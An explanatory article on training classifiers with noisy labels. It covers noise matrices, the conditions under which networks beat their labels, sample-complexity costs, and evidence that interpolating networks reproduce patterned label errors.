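# Learning from noisy labels: when neural networks become more accurate than the labels they were trained on

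## What label noise is, and how a model can exceed its labels

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples. The labels may come from a radiologist who marks scans, a crowd worker who types "dog" under a photograph, or a program that uses the text around a picture on a web page. During training, a neural network adjusts its parameters until its outputs fit those labels. Some of the labels are wrong. Label noise means the differences between the labels in a training set and the true ones.

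Estimates of the amount of label noise vary. The introduction to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets at roughly 5%, and mentions language models as a recent source of wrong labels. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reported rates from 8.0% to 38.5%.

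Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Who Said What* that a model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, as long as the label errors are random. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with 80% of the training labels wrong, and it misread only 8.23% of the test images. Both the result and the condition follow from a short piece of mathematics.

### True labels, given labels and the noise rate

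Each training example has an input (such as an image), a true label (the correct answer) and a given label (the one in the training set). Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, treat the true label as a hidden variable, meaning that every example has one but the person training the model never observes it. The noise rate is the share of given labels that are wrong.

A published noise rate can mean either the probability that a label was replaced or the share of labels that are wrong. To make noisy labels for an experiment, researchers often take a clean dataset and, with probability p, replace each label with one drawn evenly from all C classes. The draw sometimes lands on the true class, so the share of wrong labels is p(C−1)/C, as the appendix of *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) sets out. With ten classes, a p of 50%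 makes only 45% of the labels wrong.

The difference between random labels and wrong labels matters most at the extremes. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in ten classes. With 100 added, 99% of the labels are random. But one random label in ten is correct by chance, so about 11 labels in every 101 are correct and the noise rate is 89%.

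### Kinds of error

A noise matrix is a table of the probability that each true class receives each label. Here is one for three classes, with invented figures:

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "fish" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Fish | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the correct labels. Of 100 dogs, 65 are labelled "dog", 30 "cat" and 5 "fish". If the three classes are equally common, the noise rate is the average of 30%, 35% and 5%, or about 23%. In real datasets, some labelling mistakes are also much more common than others. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles are labelled as the broader class "projectile", while a missile is very unlikely to be labelled "wool".

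Label noise is class-dependent when the probability of each label depends only on the true class, not on the individual image, so a single matrix describes it completely. In the simplest case, symmetric noise, every wrong label is equally likely. At the other extreme is pair noise, where all the errors from one class go to one other class. Instance-dependent noise needs different matrices for different inputs, because labellers make more errors, or different ones, on some images than on others. According to *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), crowd labelling produces both class-dependent and instance-dependent noise, because people make random slips on any image and also make particular errors on images they find hard to classify.

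Label errors can also be random or systematic. A random error is a wrong label drawn by chance, which nothing in the input predicts. A systematic error recurs in the same way for the same kind of input, so a model with enough examples can learn it. Suppose a labeller records every seven with a bar through its stem as a four. These sevens might be only 2% of the dataset, but all of them are labelled as fours. When one false rule consistently produces errors across many cases, as it does here, the errors are also coherent.

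Many noise matrices describe errors that are partly random and partly predictable. In the table above, which dogs get a wrong label is random, but the wrong label is usually "cat".

### Two measures of accuracy

A model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the labels of a test set, and test sets contain errors too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the test labels in ten widely used datasets are wrong, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set. They measured original accuracy against the given labels, and corrected accuracy after human reviewers had fixed or removed the wrong ones. The correction barely changed the models' overall rankings. But on the mislabelled images, larger networks scored higher than smaller ones against the given labels and lower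 against the corrected ones.

An extreme case shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose 80% of the labels in a digit dataset are wrong, in both the training and test sets, and every wrong label is the next digit up. A model that reads every digit correctly will match only 20% of the test labels. A model that always answers with the next digit up will match 80% of them, even though all its answers are wrong.

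Only accuracy against the true labels can show that a model has exceeded its labels. Many experiments therefore start from a clean dataset, and the researchers corrupt only the training labels. When the data is naturally noisy, someone has to establish the true labels separately, at some expense. For a set of eye scans on which doctors often disagreed, Guan and colleagues relied on three retinal specialists, who discussed each disputed test image until they reached a consensus.

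### What cross-entropy training aims at

The last layer of a classification network outputs a probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy. For a single example, cross-entropy is −log of the probability the model assigned to the given label. There is almost no loss when that probability is near 1, and the loss is very large when it is near 0.

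Now take all the examples that share some input x. Let qₖ be the share of them whose given label is k, and let pₖ be the model's probability for k. The average loss on these examples is

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, splits this into two parts:

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ + Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the labels. It does not contain p, so training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only if pₖ = qₖ for every class. The loss therefore has exactly one minimum, where the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of the given labels for that input.

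The true labels appear nowhere in this derivation. Training aims at the distribution of what the labellers wrote, mistakes included. The improvement comes at the next step, when the model has to give one answer. A labeller's label is a single draw from the distribution. If the model instead returns its most probable answer, it returns the peak of the distribution, and the peak is right wherever the true label keeps a plurality, meaning more of the labels than any single alternative has, though not necessarily more than half. (A model that drew its answer at random from the same probabilities would be wrong as often as its labels.)

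This derivation assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution. In a real training set, each image usually occurs once, with one label. The label frequencies for an input are therefore really frequencies over images that the network treats alike, and a large network can push its training loss below the ideal by memorising individual labels, including wrong ones. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, compared two ways of training with noisy labels on the CIFAR image datasets. When they fitted only a linear classifier, using features from a network that had never seen the noisy labels, accuracy stayed almost flat as they added noise. When they trained a whole network, a ResNet-50, on the noisy labels, accuracy fell. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a particular network reaches the target described by the derivation.

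### Ten digits and labels that are 80% wrong

This example uses images of the digit 3 under three patterns of noise. Each share is the fraction of these images given a particular label, which is also the probability that an ideally trained model would assign to that label.

| Noise | "3" | "4" | Each of the other eight | Most probable answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% wrong, spread evenly | 20% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 3 |
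| 80% wrong, all to the next digit up | 20% | 80% | 0% | 4 |
| 90% wrong, spread evenly | 10% | 10% | 10% | ten-way tie |

In the first row, the nine wrong digits split 80% of the labels, about 8.9% each. The true digit has 20%, more than twice as many as any of them. The same holds for every other digit, so the ideal model is right every time, although four in five of its training labels were wrong. It gives the correct digit a probability of only 20%, and its average loss, using natural logarithms, is 2.26. A model that put 99% on the correct digit would have a loss of 5.44, so training pushes the probability down towards 20%. A model that assigned equal probability to all ten digits would have a loss of 2.30, only slightly more than the ideal model's. This small difference gives some idea of how weak the signal is and why learning from such labels takes a lot of data.

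In the second row the labels are exactly as accurate as before, but the ideal model is wrong every time because it predicts the next digit up, with 80% confidence. More data would only reinforce this error. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) remark in *Co-teaching* that when pair noise exceeds 50%, a model cannot learn the right labels without additional assumptions. As the table shows, nothing in such a dataset distinguishes a mislabelled 3 from a correctly labelled 4.

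Between these extremes, whether the true digit remains the most common label depends on how concentrated the errors are. If 80% of the labels are wrong, it does so as long as each wrong digit receives less than a quarter of the errors. The pattern of errors doesn't matter when fewer than half of the labels are wrong, because the true digit then has a majority.

That last rule applies to each input separately, so a low average noise rate can hide a group of inputs whose labels are mostly wrong. The labeller who records barred sevens as fours may produce a dataset with a noise rate of only 2%, but the ideal model will repeat the error on every barred seven and be no more accurate than its labels. If the noise were spread evenly, the ideal model would correct every error even at a noise rate of 80%.

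Even spreading has its limit too. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) contains a lemma that shows where it lies. Write t for the true probability of a class and ε for the noise rate. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, the share of given labels for that class is

(1 − 10ε/9) · t + ε/9

At a noise rate of 80% this comes to t/9 + 0.089. The differences between classes shrink to a ninth of their size, but the classes stay in the same order. At 90% the bracket is zero and each digit gets 10% of the labels whatever the image shows, so the labels carry no information. Beyond 90% the true digit is the least frequent label. The limit is (K−1)/K for K classes, or 50% for two. Zhu and colleagues checked this in simulations with a small network on MNIST, where test accuracy held up until the noise rate came close to 90% and then collapsed.

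They also proved the general result that, when every input has exactly one correct answer, the best classifier for the given labels is also the best for the true labels if and only if, at every input, the diagonal entry of the noise matrix is the largest in its row. The cat, dog and fish matrix meets this condition.

Ambiguous inputs demand more. Take a blurred photograph that shows a dog with probability 52% and a cat with probability 48%. To find the share of each given label, multiply each true probability by the matching entry in the matrix and add up:

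- "cat": 0.48 × 0.70 + 0.52 × 0.30 = 49.2%
- "dog": 0.48 × 0.25 + 0.52 × 0.65 = 45.8%

Labellers in this example call dogs cats slightly more often than the reverse, so "cat" is now the most likely label and the ideal model gives the worse answer. Zhu and colleagues showed that only evenly spread noise below the limit rules this out for every possible input, though the noise rate may differ from one input to the next. Noise that favours particular classes can always change the most likely label for some input where two classes are almost equally likely.

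There are three views of training on noisy labels. The first is that random errors cancel, so a model can become far more accurate than its labels. The second is that networks reproduce their labels, including the errors, whenever the errors follow a pattern. The third is that a model can distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones and need not count every label equally. The disagreement matters for language models because they also train with cross-entropy, using the next word of mostly human text as the label, and people copy one another's mistakes.

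## The view that random errors cancel

On this view, random label errors do little except increase the amount of data a network needs. The wrong labels are spread across many different answers while the correct ones agree, so with enough examples the network learns the correct answer. Most of the evidence comes from two sets of experiments in 2017. The theory is older and quantifies how much extra data is needed.

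### A network more accurate than its teacher

Guan and colleagues gave each MNIST training label a fixed probability of being changed to one of the other nine digits. A changed label is always wrong, so this probability is also the labels' error rate.

They corrupted the labels once, before training began. If they had drawn new errors on every pass through the data, the network would have been trained on each image with many different labels and could have averaged them. Because the errors were fixed, a 3 labelled "7" kept that label throughout training, and any averaging had to be across different images of 3s.

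The network was simple: two convolutional layers, which look for local patterns in the image, then a hidden layer of 32 units and an output for each digit. They trained it on 50,000 images and used another 10,000 to choose the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the scale of the initial weights. These were its error rates on MNIST's 10,000 test images, whose labels they left alone:

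| Training labels wrong | Test error |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

With half the labels wrong, the network's error rate was only 1.28 percentage points higher than with clean labels. With 80% wrong, the teacher that supplied the labels made nearly ten times as many errors as the network. At still higher noise rates, the network's error rate rose steeply. It has to rise somewhere before 90%, because at that rate the labels carry no information. Guan and colleagues conclude that a network's teacher does not limit its performance, "provided the teacher's errors are random".

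They also estimated how many noisy labels are worth one clean label. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which seeing a label reduces uncertainty about the true digit. A clean label removes all of the uncertainty between ten equally common digits, which is ln 10, or about 2.3. A label from a teacher who is wrong 80% of the time removes only 0.044. (This is also the gap between the ideal model's loss and the loss from guessing evenly in the worked example above.) By this measure, 60,000 noisy labels are worth

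60,000 × 0.044 / 2.3 ≈ 1,148 clean labels.

In practice, about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results. An error rate of 8.23% is remarkable beside the teacher's 80%, but a network could reach a similar rate with a sixtieth of the data if the labels were correct. The number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label falls quickly as the noise falls. When 80% of the labels are wrong, it takes more than fifty. When 50% are wrong, the same calculation gives 0.51 per label, so it takes four or five.

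### Adding random labels to a clean dataset

Replacing correct labels with wrong ones raises the noise rate and also reduces the number of correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping a fixed set of clean examples and adding α randomly labelled examples for each clean one. They trained standard networks with ordinary cross-entropy and used no method for finding or correcting label errors.

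| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Labels correct, including by chance | Best network | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 100 | 11% | 4-layer convolutional network | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18% | 101-layer residual network | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 17% | 18-layer residual network | 70% (top-5) |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and its usual measure is top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the five the network rates most probable.

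Accuracy depended heavily on the type of network. On MNIST with 100 random labels per clean one, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% accuracy. Networks with hidden layers but no convolutions did better, and the convolutional network did best. On CIFAR-10, the large residual network lost less accuracy than smaller convolutional networks.

Rolnick and colleagues obtained so many random labels by using each image repeatedly, once with its correct label and 100 times with a random one. This may let the network average over a single image's labels, which Guan's group had ruled out, but the advantage is small. An MNIST image gets 11 correct labels on average and 10 for each wrong digit, so for most images some wrong digit gets more labels than the correct one by chance. The network still has to pool evidence across images. As a check, they took 2,500 clean examples, put the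 random labels either on the same images or on other MNIST images, and found essentially identical results. MNIST has only about 23 other training images for each of those 2,500, so this check cannot extend to 100 random labels per clean label.

They next made the noise uneven. With 20 random labels per clean one and evenly spread errors, the true digit has about 14% of the labels and each wrong digit about 9.5%. They raised the share of one wrong digit in steps until it tied with the true digit, and ranked the remaining digits below it. In one version the favoured wrong digit was the one that networks most often confuse with the true digit, in another it was the one they confuse least, and in a third the order was random. In all three, accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the two digits were almost tied, so the plurality condition held in trained networks even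 when the true digit's lead was narrow.

Errors that favoured easily confused digits did slightly less harm than errors that favoured digits chosen at random. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why networks often do well on real noisy datasets, where people tend to mix up similar classes.

Another experiment varied which images carried the random labels. Adding randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 about half as much as adding mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did. Adding images of pure static had no appreciable effect. Random labels therefore do the most harm on images that resemble the ones the network has to classify.

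All of this depends on having enough clean examples. On MNIST, accuracy rose steeply once the clean set passed a critical size and then levelled off. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000.

### How the errors cancel

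A network trains on small groups of examples called batches. For each example, the gradient shows how to change the parameters to lower the loss, and the network takes a step in the average direction for the batch. Rolnick and colleagues propose that the contributions of random labels roughly cancel in this average, while those of correct labels add up.

With cross-entropy, each example pushes the output layer's score for every class by the difference between the target (1 for the given label, 0 for the others) and the network's current probability for that class. Suppose an untrained network gives each digit a probability of 10% and is shown eleven images of a 3. Ten have random labels that happen to include each digit once, and the other has a clean label.

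1. An image labelled "7" pushes the score for 7 up by 0.9 and every other score down by 0.1.
2. Over the ten random labels, each digit receives one push of +0.9 and nine of −0.1. These add up to zero.
3. The clean label pushes the score for 3 up by 0.9 and the others down by 0.1, and nothing opposes it.
4. Averaged over the eleven images, the push towards 3 is 0.9/11, or about 0.08.

The network moves in the same direction as it would with clean labels, but with an eleventh of the force.

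The random labels cancel exactly only while the network gives every digit the same probability. Once it gives 3 a higher probability, they start to pull the probabilities back towards an even spread. If 3 has a probability of 50%, each random label pushes the score for 3 down by 0.4 on average, so ten of them easily outweigh the clean label's push of +0.5. The pushes balance when the probability of 3 is about 18%, the true share of "3" among the labels. Each wrong digit then has about 9%, so 3 is still the most probable answer.

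Rolnick and colleagues wrote this balance as a loss function. For m classes, and averaged over the images, it is

−[1/(1+α)] · log p(true class) − [α/(m(1+α))] · Σₖ log pₖ

The first term is lowest when the network is certain of the true class, and the second is lowest when it gives all classes equal probability. Training on clean labels with this loss simulates training on noisy labels in infinitely large batches, where chance has no effect. A two-layer convolutional network trained this way on MNIST lost no accuracy as α increased.

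Chance plays a large part in real batches. A batch of 128 with 100 random labels for every clean one contains about 13 images of each digit. On average, 1.4 of them have the correct label and 1.3 have each wrong label, so a wrong label will often outnumber the correct one in a single batch. Larger batches average over more labels, and in tests with batches of 32 to 256, the larger ones made the network more robust. A lower learning rate has a similar effect, because the network changes only a little at each step and the errors of many successive batches can offset one another. On CIFAR-10, a learning rate that was best for clean labels made training unstable with noisy ones, and the best rate fell as the noise increased.

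Rolnick and colleagues call the cancellation within batches only "one possible explanation", and their evidence leaves room for others. The special loss function removes the chance variation between batches, but it also removes every individual wrong label that a network might memorise. Its success shows that random noise is harmless when data is unlimited, but not how much cancellation within batches helps when data is limited.

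### How much extra data the errors cost

The theory of learning from random errors goes back to *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988). In their example, a customs officer learns to recognise smugglers by their appearance. During training, inspectors search every traveller and tell the officer who was smuggling, but each report has a fixed chance η of being wrong. The officer has a finite list of possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest reports.

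Suppose a rule is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a report either when the rule is wrong and the report is right, or when the rule is right and the report is wrong. The expected rate of disagreement is therefore

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the reports. Every other rule disagrees more often as long as η is below a half. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) stresses that random noise leaves the expected ranking of the rules unchanged but multiplies the gaps between them by 1 − 2η, which shrinks them. At a noise rate of 40%, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of reports and a rule that is wrong about one traveller in ten disagrees with 42%, so a gap of ten points shrinks to two.

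The number of examples needed to tell two frequencies apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. This is where the cost comes from. In Diochnos's statement of the theorem, the following number of examples is enough:

m ≥ 2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) · ln(2N/δ)

N is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate the officer tolerates, and δ is the acceptable chance of getting a worse rule. For a million rules, 20% error and a 2% chance of failure, the formula gives about 920 examples without noise and 23,000 at a noise rate of 40%, which is 25 times as many.

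| Noise rate (two classes) | Gap shrinks to | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |
| 49% | 2% | 2,500 times |

Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had already calculated a bound with a better dependence on ε in 1987. According to *Noise in Classification* (2020), the number of examples needs to grow only as 1/ε when errors are random, but as 1/ε² when they can take any form. The factor for the noise rate η cannot be removed. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) includes a theorem, without the full proof, that every learner, even one with access to quantum data, needs a number of examples that grows as 1/(1 − 2η)².

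The same inverse-square law fits the experiments on digits, although they involve ten classes and neural networks. With α random labels per clean one, the true digit's share of the labels exceeds each wrong digit's share by 1/(1+α), so the total amount of data needed should grow as (1+α)². This predicts a 21-fold increase as α rises from 10 to 50, and the measured totals of 22,000 and 510,000 differ by a factor of 23. Since only one example in 1+α is clean, the number of clean examples needed should grow roughly in proportion to 1+α. Rolnick and colleagues describe this growth as slightly faster than linear.

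The two MNIST results also agree with each other. If the clean set was all 60,000 training images, adding 100 random labels for each produces about six million labels, which by the mutual-information measure contain about as much information as 1,130 clean ones. The figure for labels that are 80% wrong is almost the same, at 1,148. The accuracies were also similar, at 91% and just under 92% respectively. The comparison is rough, because the networks were different and one experiment reused its images, but it suggests that both results reflect how much information the labels contained.

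But the theorem does not guarantee that a neural network will succeed. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable (NP-complete), even for very simple kinds of rule. More fundamentally, the theorem applies only to a limited set of rules or, as Diochnos explains, at least a set of limited capacity. If a network is large enough to memorise its labels, the function with the fewest disagreements reproduces the noise.

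### Conditions on the results

Both sets of experiments relied on clean test labels, which experts still have to provide, as Rolnick and colleagues point out. They add that clean labels always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones.

Clean labels may also have helped the researchers choose settings. Rolnick and colleagues trained separate models at four learning rates for each noise level and kept the one that performed best, but they don't say which images they used to measure performance. Guan and colleagues don't say whether the 10,000 labels they used for tuning were noisy. If those labels were also 80% wrong, a network with a true accuracy of 92% would match 19.1% of them, and one with an accuracy of 80% would match 17.8%. 10,000 images are enough to detect that difference and reject a bad setting, but hardly enough for fine adjustments. Someone with only noisy labels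 would probably get somewhat worse results than the published ones.

The most important condition is that the errors did not depend on the individual image. Angluin and Laird give an example of what can happen when they do. Suppose there are two kinds of case, both truly positive. The common kind makes up 90% of the data and has 48% of its labels wrong. The rare kind makes up 10% and has 60% wrong. The overall noise rate is 49.2%, just below half, and the correct rule disagrees with that same share of the labels. A rule that gets every rare case wrong disagrees with only 47.2%.

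Massart noise, whose rate varies between inputs but is always below one half, avoids this problem. Deliberate corruption is far more damaging. According to Diochnos, if an adversary can replace both the inputs and the labels of some examples, no learner can in general guarantee an error rate of ε unless the share of corrupted examples is below ε/(1+ε), which is about 9% for an error rate of 10%. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly limited their claim to noise without an adversary.

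### What later work confirmed and corrected

Later measurements support the idea that correct labels reinforce one another, at least early in training. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST after shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the images. The network learned the correctly labelled images faster than the mislabelled ones. He also recorded the gradients of 400 individual examples. At 25% and 50%, the untouched examples contributed more to the fall in the loss until the network had fitted them, and then the shuffled examples contributed more. At 75%, the shuffled examples contributed more from the start because there were enough of them for their weak gradients to add up. He called the evidence for a difference per example in the first few steps somewhat significant but not overwhelming.

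All of Chatterjee's networks eventually fit every training label, including the wrong ones, but their test accuracy peaked earlier. So the cancellation described in the 2017 account happens during only part of training. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves this for a simple two-class model. During the first phase, correctly labelled examples have less and less effect on the parameters because the model already fits them, while the effect of mislabelled examples grows.

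Researchers disagree about how much harm the later phase does. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that the gradients of wrong labels remain too weak to interfere with those of correct ones, even if training continues to convergence. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that this reasoning holds only at the very beginning of training, because a small set of difficult examples dominates the gradient once the network classifies the ordinary ones correctly. The answer seems to depend on the network. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), networks were trained on cat and dog photographs where a fifth of the labels were random, and the deeper of the larger networks reached their lowest test error after memorising all the random labels. This noise is mild because half of the random labels in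 a two-class problem are right by chance.

Tests of ordinary training at higher noise rates have been less favourable than the 2017 results. *rSDNet* (2026) replaced 10% to 50% of the labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with random wrong ones. The accuracy of networks trained with standard cross-entropy fell steadily and substantially on all three datasets. Two alternative loss functions, which give less weight to labels that the network finds improbable, kept accuracy on MNIST above 95% with half the labels wrong, so the labels evidently still contained information that cross-entropy training had failed to extract. Guan's group did extract it at the same noise rate, and their very small network and tuned learning rate probably account for much of the difference. But one of the alternative loss functions, mean absolute error, did no better than guessing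 on CIFAR-10 at any noise level.

The effect of random errors also depends on the dataset. In *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026), random errors in up to 40% of labels had little effect on accuracy with most loss functions on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin lesion images, accuracy generally fell as the noise increased. These experiments replaced labels in datasets of fixed size, so more noise also meant fewer correct labels, which should reduce accuracy somewhat under the inverse-square law.

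Rolnick and colleagues found that some types of network tolerate noise better than others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, attribute this to how well a network's structure suits the true function compared with the pattern of the noise. For one task, finding the largest number of connections that any node in a graph has, they built a network whose structure matched the steps of the calculation. The network stayed accurate when they added random errors that averaged zero to the training answers. When the errors averaged 10, its test error was large because nothing in the data cancelled the shift. Its internal representations still lined up with the true answers, so a simple linear model trained on them with a few clean labels could recover those answers.

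Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, explain the robustness without reference to gradients. They found that a network's output probabilities tend to match the mix of labels among the training images most similar to the test image. With 30% of CIFAR-10 labels redrawn at random, for example, the true class should have 73% of the labels among these similar images, and each other class 3%. The network's probabilities were close to these figures. The network therefore answers correctly wherever the true label is the most common one among the similar images.

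This also explains why the network needs a lot of data. If 80% of labels are wrong, a neighbourhood of ten images has on average two correct labels and about one for each wrong digit, so a wrong digit can easily outnumber the correct one by chance. A neighbourhood of 200 has on average 40 correct labels and about 18 for each wrong digit, so this will rarely happen. The explanation holds only if the errors are scattered. When Drory and colleagues changed 20% of MNIST labels at random, the network's accuracy stayed near 100%, but when they changed the same number in concentrated groups of similar images, it fell to about 80%.

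## The view that networks reproduce their labels, errors included

When Drory and colleagues concentrated wrong labels on similar images, the errors did not cancel out, and their network learned them. On the second view of noisy training, this is the normal result, because training fits a network to its labels and so teaches it to repeat whatever mixture of right and wrong answers they contain. The best evidence for this view comes from networks that repeat errors even when correct labels outnumber them. A model that gave the most probable answer would have corrected those errors.

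### Cats labelled as objects

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) replaced the ten CIFAR-10 labels with two, "animal" and "object". They changed each cat's label to "object" with probability 30%. Cats are a tenth of the images, so 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained a WideResNet, a large image network, on 50,000 of these images until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation.

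The network classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects, and its answers for the other animals were largely unaffected. With so few errors in the labels, they might have averaged out instead. They might also have spread thinly over all the animals, since no label ever distinguished a cat from a dog.

Among cats, 70% of the labels were correct. "Animal" was therefore the most probable answer for every cat, and a model that always gave it would have been right every time. The network behaved more like a sampler, a model that draws each answer at random from the label distribution. Unlike a sampler, a trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, so the 30% of wrong answers appears only across many cats.

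Cross-entropy training alone does not explain why networks reproduce label errors, because it should make the errors appear in the predicted probabilities but not in the top answers. Nakkiran and Bansal looked only at the top answers and still found the errors there. They also found the same behaviour in decision trees, which are not trained with cross-entropy.

### From the experiment to a conjecture

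In the usual sense, a network generalizes if its error rate on new inputs is close to its error rate on the training inputs. Distributional generalization extends this to other statistics of its answers. Let T be a function that takes an input and an answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when the input is a cat and the answer is "object", and 0 otherwise. A network f generalizes distributionally, for a given family of such functions, if every T in the family satisfies

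average of T(x, f(x)) over training inputs ≈ average of T(x, f(x)) over test inputs

The usual definition covers a single function, the one that returns 1 for a wrong answer.

On the training set, an interpolating network's answers are the labels themselves. If its test answers have the same statistics, they contain the same errors at the same rates. Nakkiran and Bansal made this precise in their feature calibration conjecture. Let L be a rule that sorts inputs into groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and let y be the given label. The conjecture is that

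(L(x), f(x)) ≈ (L(x), y), to within ε

Within each group of inputs, the network gives each answer about as often as that answer appears in the labels. The tolerance ε limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event.

The formal conjecture allows more deviation from the label errors than the experiment showed. When trained on the ten true classes, the WideResNet misclassified about 4% of test images, so ε is about 0.04 for this grouping. The mislabelled cats were 3% of the images, so the network could have corrected all of them without violating the conjecture. Experiments with more label errors are stricter tests. In one, each CIFAR-10 class kept half of its labels and lost 30% to one other class and 20% to another. The WideResNet's errors on the test set had the same pattern at similar rates, although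 the correct label was the most common one in every class.

### How fine a pattern a network can copy

The conjecture covers only groups that the network could learn to recognise, which Nakkiran and Bansal call distinguishable features. L is distinguishable if the same kind of network, trained on n inputs labelled by group, puts new inputs in the right group with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Whether L is distinguishable depends on the type of network, the number of examples and the inputs, but not on the labels of the actual task.

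A fully connected network (one without convolutions) got about 37% of CIFAR-10 images wrong when trained on the true classes, and it could not reliably tell cats from dogs. The cat experiment failed with this network because it could not recognise cats well enough to confine the error to them.

A network may still be able to distinguish broad groups when it cannot distinguish the narrower groups within them. AlexNet, an early image network, identified only 56.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, but it could separate dogs from everything else with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers made up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet labelled a similar share, 20.9%, as terriers, although it often chose the wrong dogs and could not identify breeds reliably.

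A better network, or the same network with more data, can distinguish finer groups and therefore copy errors confined to those groups. For example, if a labeller records barred sevens as fours, the wrong labels look like a small random error among all sevens until the network can tell barred sevens from plain ones, when they form a consistent rule. This fits the finding of Northcutt's group that larger networks agreed more often with the wrong labels in test sets.

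### A proof for nearest neighbours

Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for one simple method, the one-nearest-neighbour classifier. Given a test input x, the classifier finds the most similar training input, called the nearest neighbour x′, and returns that neighbour's label y′.

1. The classifier's answer for x is y′, so the pair to study is (L(x), y′).
2. L is distinguishable for this method, which means that x and x′ belong to the same group with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Replacing L(x) with L(x′) therefore changes the distribution by at most ε.
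3. Assume that the nearest neighbour of a random test input is itself distributed almost like a random input, to within δ. Then (L(x′), y′) is within δ of the distribution of groups and labels in the data.

The total difference is at most ε + δ. For the cats, this means the nearest neighbour of a test cat is nearly always another cat, and 30% of those cats are labelled "object". The proof does not need an infinite training set.

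The theorem fails if the classifier takes a vote among several neighbours, because the vote returns the plurality label. It holds if the classifier instead picks one of those neighbours at random. The paper contains no corresponding proof for neural networks, but Nakkiran and Bansal present the theorem as evidence that interpolating networks depend on nearby training examples in a similar way.

They found preliminary support for this in an experiment on MNIST. They labelled 40% of the zeros as ones and trained 100 kernel classifiers, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. Each classifier had its own random sample of 5,000 images, with fresh errors. For a typical test image, the distribution of the 100 predictions was close to that of the labels, with an average total variation distance of 0.036. So whether a classifier misclassifies a particular zero seems to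 depend largely on which errors were in its training sample.

### Which models do this

The experiments covered several kinds of model, all trained to interpolation:

| Model | Task | What the labels contained | What the model did on test inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10, two labels | Ten classes, with label 1 given to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of each | Gave label 1 at similar rates |
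| Decision tree | Types of DNA splice junction | One class relabelled as another, up to 50% of the time | Repeated the errors at similar rates |
| Gaussian kernel | MNIST | Errors from a random noise matrix | Reproduced the matrix |
| Several networks and a kernel | CIFAR-10 with unequal classes | No added errors, but ten times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest | Gave each answer in roughly the right proportion, with test errors of 9% to 41% |

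The kernel results deviated somewhat from the prediction in places. The conjecture also applies only to "natural" distributions, and Nakkiran and Bansal acknowledge that they cannot yet say exactly which distributions and classifiers qualify.

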